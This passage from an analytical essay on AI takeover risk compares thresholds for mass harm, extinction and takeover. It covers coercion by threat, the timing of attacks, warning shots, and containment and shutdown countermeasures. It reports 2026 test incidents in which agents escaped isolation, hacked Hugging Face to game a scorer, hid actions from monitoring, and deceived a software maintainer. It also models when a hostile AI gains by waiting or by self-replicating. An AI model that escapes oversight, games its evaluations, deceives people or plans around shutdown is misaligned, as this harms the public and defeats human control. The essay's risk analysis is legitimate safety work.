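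The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of a much smaller event, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level within five years. Much of the difference between these figures and the tournament's comes from what counts as a catastrophe, so comparing them directly would exaggerate any rise in experts' alarm. The tournament's threshold of 10 per cent of humanity is 820 million people, while a financial loss alone could qualify in the newer surveys.

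### Control without extermination

Even if killing everyone is extremely difficult, an AI could defeat humanity by ruling the survivors. Let *E* be the level of capability at which an AI could kill everyone, and *R* the level at which it could permanently rule people. The takeover threshold *T* is whichever is lower:

*T* = min(*E*, *R*).

RAND's study is about *E*. However high *E* turns out to be, *T* could still be low if *R* is low.

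In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory uses the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 to argue that *R* is low. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. The Observatory infers that a conqueror needed to kill only about 0.01 per cent of the population. The same proportion of the present world population would be roughly one million people, which is below the ten million deaths that Sotala used to define a catastrophe. An AI could therefore, in principle, take over before reaching that threshold.

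The Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam makes conquest look easier than it is. The deaths in Rotterdam were only part of Dutch losses in the war, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded with tanks and paratroops. An AI that could bomb one city but had no army would be in a much weaker position. The surrender also would not count as a takeover in the sense used here, because the Dutch government continued the war from London and Allied forces liberated the country in 1945. But if an AI had defeated every government, people could not rely on outside help.

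An AI might also take over with hardly any deaths. Shulman describes a world in which people have built largely automated armed forces without knowing that hostile AIs control them. The takeover might then consist of the machines disobeying an order.

A commenter accuses the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND deliberately asked about extinction. The accusation is fair if the Observatory claims to have refuted RAND's findings. The Observatory's better point is that an AI could gain control first and kill people later. An AI that ruled the world would not have to hide its plans or finish before society collapsed. It could order people to build the machines that would replace them, and could take centuries if necessary. It would still need the wish to kill everyone, but RAND's other three requirements would become much easier to meet.

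So the obstacles that make extinction hard would protect people mainly from an AI that had not yet taken over.

### Deaths after a takeover

Vermeer's team thought that extinction would require an AI that wanted to cause it. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disagrees for the case where AIs already hold nearly all power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he argues that AIs that gave no weight to keeping people alive could kill the survivors as a side effect of industry. If they expanded their factories and power plants as fast as possible, they might boil the oceans or use up the living world for energy and materials.

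But the AIs would give up little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt expects this to delay their expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He thinks the delay would lose them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually obtain, so even a slight reason to spare people might be enough. That reason might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, or were competing so fiercely that none could accept the delay. They might also neglect to keep people alive, much as human organisations neglect easy tasks that matter very little to them.

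Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that it exists and suffices is then

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.

After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industry at about 15 per cent. He adds about 4 points for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5 for killing during the takeover or to secure it. The result is a chance of extinction of roughly 25 per cent. He expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the remaining cases, which makes the expected share of deaths

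0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and the answer depends mostly on the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care about people at least a little. A commenter on the post puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With 15 per cent instead, the first calculation gives 0.12, and extinction after a takeover becomes likely. So when people take comfort in how hard extinction would be, it matters whether they mean extinction by an attack or extinction under AI rule.

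### Coercion by threat

Threats of mass harm could also lead to takeover. An AI that could kill most of humanity might never have to do so, because governments might meet its demands. Shulman made this argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, which lists the threat of mutually assured destruction with biological weapons among the ways an AI could take over. Under mutually assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither dares to attack first.

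Like Karnofsky, Shulman starts from the danger that people will physically destroy the AI's servers. To prevent this, the AI needs what Shulman calls "hard power", the ability to refuse human interference. If it could credibly threaten to kill most people in response to an attack, governments might leave the servers alone. It could also offer technology to countries that cooperated, making a united response harder. Shulman thinks we should assume that such an AI would bargain at least as well as an effective human politician.

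On this argument, an AI at the harm threshold could use its capacity for harm to reach the takeover threshold.

Nuclear weapons have helped states deter invasion but have not let them rule the world. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, yet the Soviet Union kept its control over eastern Europe. Deterring an attack is much easier than making an opponent surrender, because people who expect to lose everything by giving in have little reason to do so. An AI's threats might therefore protect it from attack without giving it control.

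If an AI were growing quickly, though, threatening mass harm might protect it from attack for long enough to make takeover possible. With access to factories and computers, it might become a thousand times more powerful over the following years, and at some point it would no longer need the threat. A nuclear state that nobody dares to invade does not usually grow that much.

A government facing such a threat would have to compare the danger of acting with the danger of waiting. Suppose that an attack would stop the AI, but that there is a probability *q* that the AI would carry out its threat first, with a loss of *D*. If the government leaves the AI alone, there is a probability *t* that it will eventually take over, with a loss of *L*. Attacking has the lower expected loss when

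*qD* < *tL*.

If the government considers the two losses equally bad, it should attack whenever *q* is smaller than *t*. The AI would therefore want people to believe that its threat was real and its ambitions were limited. For example, it might promise to stay within an agreed territory, and some governments might believe the promise while others did not.

The AI would find it difficult to make the threat credible. If it still depended on human workers, it would have good reason not to carry out the threat, though it would have nothing more to lose once an attack was about to destroy it anyway. People might also doubt that it had the weapon. A demonstration would remove that doubt but would kill people, show governments what to defend against and perhaps unite them. As Nintil points out, a threat would also reveal the AI's existence, which matters most early on, when the AI has few defences.

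### Two gaps of different certainty

The gap between mass harm and extinction by direct attack is well supported. It follows partly from arithmetic. RAND's team also found serious obstacles to extinction even when it was looking for a way around them, and both groups in the forecasting tournament rated extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Unknown technology could narrow the gap, but people who claim that an AI able to kill millions could therefore kill everyone need to explain how it would reach the survivors.

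There is less evidence for a gap between mass harm and takeover. RAND did not study it, and the tournament's questions about deaths do not measure it. Some estimates suggest that AI could take control more easily than it could cause extinction. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) compares the arrival of advanced AI with sets of past events that might resemble it, and finds that the expected degree of AI control over the world is far higher than the chance of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and choosing the events involved many subjective judgements. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, gives a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover and a 20 per cent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The similar numbers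 do not mean that the two would happen together, since people could die in large numbers without a takeover or survive one.

A wide gap would not necessarily mean fewer deaths either. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to be more likely to kill a large share of humanity while trying to take over, because they would have more trouble winning any other way. A very powerful AI might disarm people without much killing, whereas one barely strong enough to take over might start a pandemic to weaken its opponents. Failed attempts could also kill many people, so the AIs that people have the best chance of defeating may include some of the deadliest.

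## Whether a failed attempt would come before a successful one

An AI that could kill millions of people but could not take over might behave well, gather strength and act only when it expected to win. It would then pass from the harm threshold to the takeover threshold without anyone noticing. The range between the thresholds helps people only if some AI alarms them before it can win and they respond in time.

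### Attacks that come too early

titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish without its queen, expects many warning shots, because high intelligence does not rule out foolishness. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy, and Brian Josephson, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, believed in psychokinesis. An AI might similarly be brilliant at mathematics and poor at geopolitics. To choose the moment for an attack, it would have to forecast how the whole world would react, and it could not run many experiments without exposing itself.

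titotal imagines 1,000 hostile AIs preparing in secret. Each needs ten years to reach a good chance of victory, but has to estimate this figure for itself. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Most of the AIs would therefore attack at roughly the right time, but people would first meet the one with the lowest estimate. The expected time of the first attack is

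10 − 2*c* years,

where *c* is the number of standard deviations by which the lowest estimate typically falls below the average. For 1,000 AIs, *c* is about 3.2, so the first attack comes after about three and a half years. For ten AIs it comes after about seven. Since each AI has an even chance of guessing too low, the chance that none of *n* AIs attacks early is 0.5^*n*, which is 12.5 per cent for three AIs and about 0.1 per cent for ten.

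In a second simulation, companies release the AIs over five years, and later versions are both stronger and better at forecasting, so the weak forecasters get a head start. Half of the first attacks came within 1.7 years, typically from an AI that was more than seven years too optimistic. titotal made up all these inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not evidence of when a real attack would come.

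The result depends heavily on the AIs making independent mistakes. If they were copies of one model, or had all learned from similar data, they might all make the same estimate. A thousand AIs with the same estimate are no more likely to attack early than a single AI, so the chance of an early attack would fall from near certainty to a half. A cautious AI could also allow for its own overconfidence and wait until it was almost sure of winning. titotal accepts that some would do this but sees no reason to think that all would.

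An early attack could change policy without killing many people. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power. One attack might also prompt other hostile AIs to attack, because they would expect people to start looking for them. On this argument, more hostile AIs would mean more warning shots. If hostile AIs were rare, people would see few attacks but would have many loyal AIs to help them.

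### How rivals make waiting dangerous

titotal's other argument is that a hostile AI has to worry about other AIs as well as people. Two systems that each want to remake the world in their own way cannot both succeed. The rival might even be the next version of the same product, if its developers have changed its goals. An AI that waits will be stronger next year, but so may its rivals.

Let *P* be an AI's chance of defeating humanity and *N* the number of AIs competing for control afterwards, each with an equal chance. The AI's overall chance of getting what it wants is

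*P* / *N*.

Suppose *P* starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while *N* starts at one. If *N* grows by half each year, the overall chance after six years is 64 per cent divided by about 11, or 5.6 per cent, so the AI gains by waiting. If *N* triples each year, the chance after six years is below 0.1 per cent, and the AI would have done better to attack at once, when its chance was 1 per cent. The AIs that improve most slowly therefore have the most reason to attack immediately, and they are also the easiest for people to defeat.

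A hostile AI could try to escape this pressure by slowing its rivals down. It might sabotage other companies' research, or arrange for a rival to carry out a small, frightening attack so that people would restrict new AI development but keep the systems that seemed safe. People's response to this warning shot would then give the hostile AI more time.

The AIs might also cooperate. A group that shared knowledge could grow faster than any member alone and wait until victory was nearly certain. titotal doubts that such a group would last, because every member would expect the others to turn on it eventually, and an AI could win people's trust by informing on the rest. But this argument depends on the AIs wanting incompatible things. Copies of one model might have similar enough goals to share a victory, and would then have much less reason to betray each other.

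### A choice between now and next year

The pressures can be put into one calculation. Suppose an AI would succeed with probability *p* if it attacked now and *p*′ if it attacked in a year, and that it has a probability *s* of lasting the year without people replacing it. If it regards a failed attack and replacement as equally bad, it should wait when

*s* × *p*′ > *p*.

Suppose an AI's attack would have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding now and a 90 per cent chance in a year. If the AI has a 50 per cent chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it a 45 per cent chance of success, so it waits. If it has only a 30 per cent chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it a 27 per cent chance, so it attacks now. The two choices are equal when its chance of lasting the year is one third.

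Overconfidence can lead an AI to attack too early. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of lasting the year should wait, which gives it a 45 per cent chance of success overall, but if it wrongly believes that an immediate attack has a 60 per cent chance, it will attack. This connects titotal's two arguments, that fear of replacement makes an early attack tempting and that a poor forecast can make it look better than it is.

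The assumption that replacement is as bad as failure also matters. An AI might expect its successor to share some of its goals. Count success as 1, a failed attack as 0 and replacement as 0.1. With a 30 per cent chance of lasting the year, waiting is now worth

(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.34,

and the AI waits after all. So even an AI that people were likely to replace might stay quiet if it expected its successor to carry on some of its work.

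An early attack with a 30 per cent chance of working is also a poor warning, because people might lose before they could learn from it.

### Why there might be no clear warning

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would give no warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes and let people shut it down at the last moment, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the danger might not grow in visible steps.

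A related argument is that only a narrow range of capabilities would let an AI frighten people and still lose, and that an AI in that range would realise this and wait. That seems plausible if a warning shot has to be an attempt to seize a country, but much less plausible if lesser events count, since many people who could never conquer a country have killed or terrified others. An AI that embezzled money, threatened its users or refused orders in a war would also alarm people, even if it had no plan to take over.

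But people might learn the wrong lesson from these lesser failures. Developers would train their systems not to embezzle or threaten people, because otherwise nobody would buy them. If this training eliminated all visible misbehaviour, the only hostile systems left would be those that waited before acting.

Quiet behaviour by a very capable AI would be hard to interpret for the same reason. The AI might have no wish to harm people. It might be waiting, or it might become hostile after a further increase in ability. How reassuring the quiet is depends on how likely a hostile AI would be to reveal itself. Suppose people start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI is hostile. If a hostile AI would reveal itself 80 per cent of the time, a quiet period lowers that estimate to

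(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

If a hostile AI would reveal itself 10 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 47 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a rate closer to 10 per cent, while titotal would expect a higher one.

Even a clear warning might not help. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could work out the probable cause and fix it. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that the COVID pandemic did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts still disagree about whether a laboratory leak caused it.

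An event will produce a useful response only if it frightens people, comes early enough and is obviously connected to AI. A pandemic designed with an AI's help would frighten people, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved. Governments might also decide they needed better AI to develop vaccines. Armed forces that saw AI-controlled drones win a battle would probably want more of them.

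Cyberattacks have a mixed record as warnings. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. The resulting queues for petrol, more than the hackers' skill, got the White House involved.

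Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could make good use of a warning. After the 11 September attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Similarly, a modest AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government already wanted one. A ban would make it less likely that anyone builds an AI above the takeover threshold, but it would not improve people's chances against such an AI once it existed.

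### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and removed some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to contact each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for researchers.

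METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

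The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never turned on that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The damage was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took passwords and a limited amount of other private data. Separately, on 19 July, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

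People had several chances to notice that something was wrong. The table follows OpenAI's account, except for the 13 July entry, which comes from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
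| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to a hacking test | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert came after agents had overloaded an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public statement | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
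| 19 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach | It told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

OpenAI's decisive alert therefore came eight days after the break-in began, six days after Hugging Face had ended it, and nearly eight weeks after the first sign in late May. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who similarly said that OpenAI noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

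Better monitoring could probably have shortened the delay. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had such monitors in July but had not applied them to these tests. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because it is OpenAI's own and its engineers had improved the monitors after studying the incident. It also depends on agents writing down what they intend to do.

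OpenAI responded much more strongly than it had to the earlier signs. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. When it published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

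Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Australian government's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the attack. The notice drew attention to "the significant opportunities and emerging risks" of such agents but did not call for developers to stop building them.

### Britain's tests on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

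In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, using invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

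On the morning of 28 July, AISI's own security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI responded far faster than OpenAI had to its own early signs. But the first unsanctioned actions had gone unnoticed for up to three days, because nobody had built monitoring to watch the exercise as it ran. AISI has since started to add such monitoring and to restrict internet access in its tests. It also planned an outside review by METR.

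AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs it misdescribed the task, so agents wrongly believed they could not solve it by permitted means. However, some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet tell whether the agents always knew that the people they were deceiving were real.

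### What the incidents are evidence for

The events of 2026 support titotal on one important point, since capable AI systems acted recklessly, and for trivial gains, long before they could have defeated anyone. Nobody died, so the incidents fall below the harm threshold. If people can learn from failures at that level, they may not have to wait for an AI that can kill millions.

They also show that a warning can change what a company does. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that people had met earlier warning signs with a collective shrug. OpenAI responded more seriously to this incident, which it calls a "warning shot", by pausing training and publishing an account of the failure. But the pause was voluntary and covered one company's training, and by late August OpenAI was already resuming some of its research under the new controls.

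The investigation only partly settles whether the comparison with Apollo 1 holds. OpenAI reconstructed what its agents did almost hour by hour and identified habits that contributed, such as cheating for reward and refusing to give up on impossible tasks. It is less sure how training produced those habits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

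The July attack is weak evidence against titotal's argument about rivalry. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But these agents had similar tasks, and two models accounted for the attack, so they had little to fight over. Their behaviour is better evidence about copies of one system than about AIs with opposed goals.

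This evidence doesn't show whether an AI would delay an attack until it had a better chance of success. The agents were trying to pass an exam, and there is no sign that they were comparing an attack now with a better one later. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that they expected weaker systems to make mistakes. No one knows what a superintelligence would do in the same position.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a gloomier conclusion than the joint report. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that they could use it to influence how the company builds and monitors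 later models. One reader replied that most routes to takeover, such as robot armies, would not exist by then. This is a good argument against a takeover within six months, but Cotra does not predict one, and the argument does not rule out a hidden presence.

Cotra's strongest evidence is that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent disguised its actions to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI still took until 19 July to act decisively. Agents that put the same effort into deceiving human investigators might have stayed hidden for much longer, so Cotra fears that this could be the last clear warning.

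OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This might make the models less willing to act against people, or it might mainly remove the clumsy behaviour that exposed the July agents. Incidents would become less frequent in either case, so OpenAI could not tell from their number alone which had happened.

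## What isolation and emergency countermeasures could achieve

A clear warning helps only if people can act on it, and their options depend mostly on where the AI is running. If every copy is on its developer's own machines, staff can restrict its access or switch it off. Once it has spread to computers around the world, governments may have to consider shutting down the internet, or detonating nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics on the ground. Those measures would harm people as well as the AI.

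### Keeping an AI in a box

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises Bostrom's list of ways to limit what a superintelligence can do. "Boxing" restricts its physical and informational contact with the world. "Stunting" means running it on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data. "Tripwires" shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Developers could also make it depend on rewards that people control.

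Boxing makes an AI less useful as well as less dangerous. An AI sealed in a metal cage with no connections could not attack anyone, but it also could not tell anyone how to cure a disease. Any channel that carries helpful answers can carry harmful ones too. Suppose people allow the AI only to answer yes or no. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million (2^20) possible messages. That is enough to pick the most promising drug from a list chemists have prepared, but not to describe a complicated new machine. Longer answers would make the AI much more useful, but would also give it more room to manipulate the people who read them.

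The people guarding a boxed AI may be the weakest part of its containment. More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in a series of conversations and tried to persuade human gatekeepers to release him. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, he often succeeded, though some gatekeepers held out. These were informal games between humans, so they show that persuasion can work but not how often a superintelligence would succeed.

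One remedy, which Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, is to require several people to agree. They point out that failed attempts at persuasion may expose the AI. If the AI has an even chance of persuading each of five people, and the attempts are independent, it persuades all five about 3 per cent of the time. Otherwise, at least one person refuses and can report the attempt. Real gatekeepers would not be fully independent, because an argument that convinces one engineer may also convince colleagues, and people tend to approve what others have already approved.

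### What the containment theorem proves

Alfonseca and colleagues take their title from their theorem that no perfect test for harmful computer programs can exist. Such a test would solve the halting problem, which is the problem of working out whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input.

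1. Suppose that somebody has a procedure called Harm. Given any program *R* and any input *D*, it always reports correctly whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and input *I*, and ask whether *T* would ever finish.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if *T* finishes. It therefore harms people if *T* finishes, and otherwise does not.
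5. Without running HaltHarm, give it to the Harm procedure. If the answer is "harmful", *T* finishes. If the answer is "harmless", *T* runs forever.
6. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence "containable" if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs the Harm procedure, so no strategy can work for every program. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, team member Iyad Rahwan says that someone watching a containment program run might never know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI.

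The theorem does not show that any particular AI is uncontainable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this point with an analogy. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can often prove things about a program they have designed to be easy to check, and have done so for an entire operating system.

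Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Methods for proving programs correct work only in restricted settings such as train scheduling, and the researchers think an AI restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that developers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. Giving up the ability to run arbitrary programs might be a considerable sacrifice, because today's AI agents do much of their useful work by writing and running code.

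The theorem's definition of containment also requires a control strategy to allow every harmless action. A cautious developer could drop that requirement and block anything that nobody had proved safe within an hour. If the proofs were sound, this rule would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block a great many harmless ones, again making the system less useful. A harder practical problem would be defining "harm" precisely enough for a proof and modeling the world in which the harm would occur. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming that people have already written a perfect set of rules.

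They also infer from Rice's theorem, a more general result about what no procedure can decide for all programs, that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this inference. Fox finds that the theorem cannot, in general, settle whether it is possible to decide if a machine has a trait such as intelligence or containment.

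Haider argues that results of this kind prove AI containment impossible, but defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Containment can work without full predictability, since most prisoners do not escape even though their guards cannot fully predict them. In the published version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues say only that "total containment" is impossible. They observe that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety, though they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but gives little indication of how long a well-built box would hold.

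### When switching it off works

Shutdown works best when people know where every copy is, control the machines and can manage without the AI. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute met these conditions in July 2026, when they ended a test within an hour of an alert. A commercial system is harder to switch off. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a hostile AI could copy itself to other servers before people reacted.

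If it did, shutting down individual copies would become a race. Let *g* be the factor by which the number of copies would grow each day if nobody interfered, and let *f* be the share that people remove each day. The number of copies then changes each day by a factor of

*g*(1 − *f*).

The number of copies falls only if *f*, the fraction people remove each day, is greater than 1 − 1/*g*, where *g* is the factor by which the AI multiplies its copies each day. If the AI doubles its copies every day, people have to remove more than half of them every day. If it makes ten new copies of each one, *g* is 11 and people have to remove more than about 91 per cent. They also have to find copies that are stored on a disk but not running, because the AI or a human helper could start those later.

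An AI is harder to shut down when people depend on it, even if there are few copies. If it helps to run hospitals, banks and the electricity grid, switching it off could kill people, so those responsible would want to be very sure of the danger first. The AI could spread while they decided. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. It found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without such a threshold, a manager who suspects a problem has to decide whether a possible disaster justifies a certain loss of service.

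### Three countermeasures with global reach

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what could be done after local shutdown has failed. Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of extinction, assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three technical measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to take quickly by itself.

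The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a very fast pulse from a nuclear weapon detonated in space that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But a building with metal siding and no windows would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may well have similar protection. Vermeer thinks the only way to know how much equipment would fail is to set off a pulse.

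The area of strong effect is also fairly small. One detonation would produce a field of more than three quarters of peak strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

The pulses could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. The pulses would probably damage power grids more reliably than shielded computers, so people could lose electricity and communications while an AI with protected hardware kept running. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable, and that cutting power to specific sites would probably be better when people know which ones to target.

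Shutting down the internet would be less violent. The aim would be to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three methods, which governments could combine.

| Method | Intended effect | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The largest network providers withdraw the routes to their addresses | Nearly the whole internet becomes unreachable | Most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and the AI might set up routes through smaller networks |
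| The operators of the root name servers shut them down | Computers can no longer look up the numerical address behind a website's name | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses directly |
| People disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables | The busiest physical links stop carrying traffic | There are over 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links |

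The second method might be the easiest to organise, since nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers are headquartered in the United States and the other three in allied countries. But domain names exist mainly for human convenience, so losing them would hinder people more than the AI. For the third method, Vermeer estimates that disabling just the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. None of the methods would remove the AI from machines it had already reached, so people would have to find and remove it without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces.

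The third option is to fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer describes programs called "digital vermin", which would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would try to delete the hostile AI, and could use whole data centres to do it, while its target might have only the machines it could break into. Vermeer thinks counter-AI is more likely to work than the other options, but no such tools exist, and they might be hard to control. Strict limits might cause a hunter/killer to lose to an opponent without them, but removing those limits might create a second rogue AI. The essay *Option control* examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If that is true, a counter-AI much weaker than its target would fail, and people would have to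 trust a very powerful one.

The options might work better together. An internet shutdown lowers the copies' daily growth rate, *g*, and a hunter/killer raises the share removed each day, *f*. If the shutdown cut daily growth from 100 to 10 per cent, people would need to remove just over 9 per cent of copies each day instead of more than half. But the shutdown would also stop the hunter/killer from reaching many of them. Vermeer suggests using counter-AI first and restricting the internet afterwards, with electromagnetic pulses as an absolute last resort.

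Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He examined only measures that one country could take quickly, so his conclusion does not cover everything governments could do if they planned together in advance.

### Rehearsing a response

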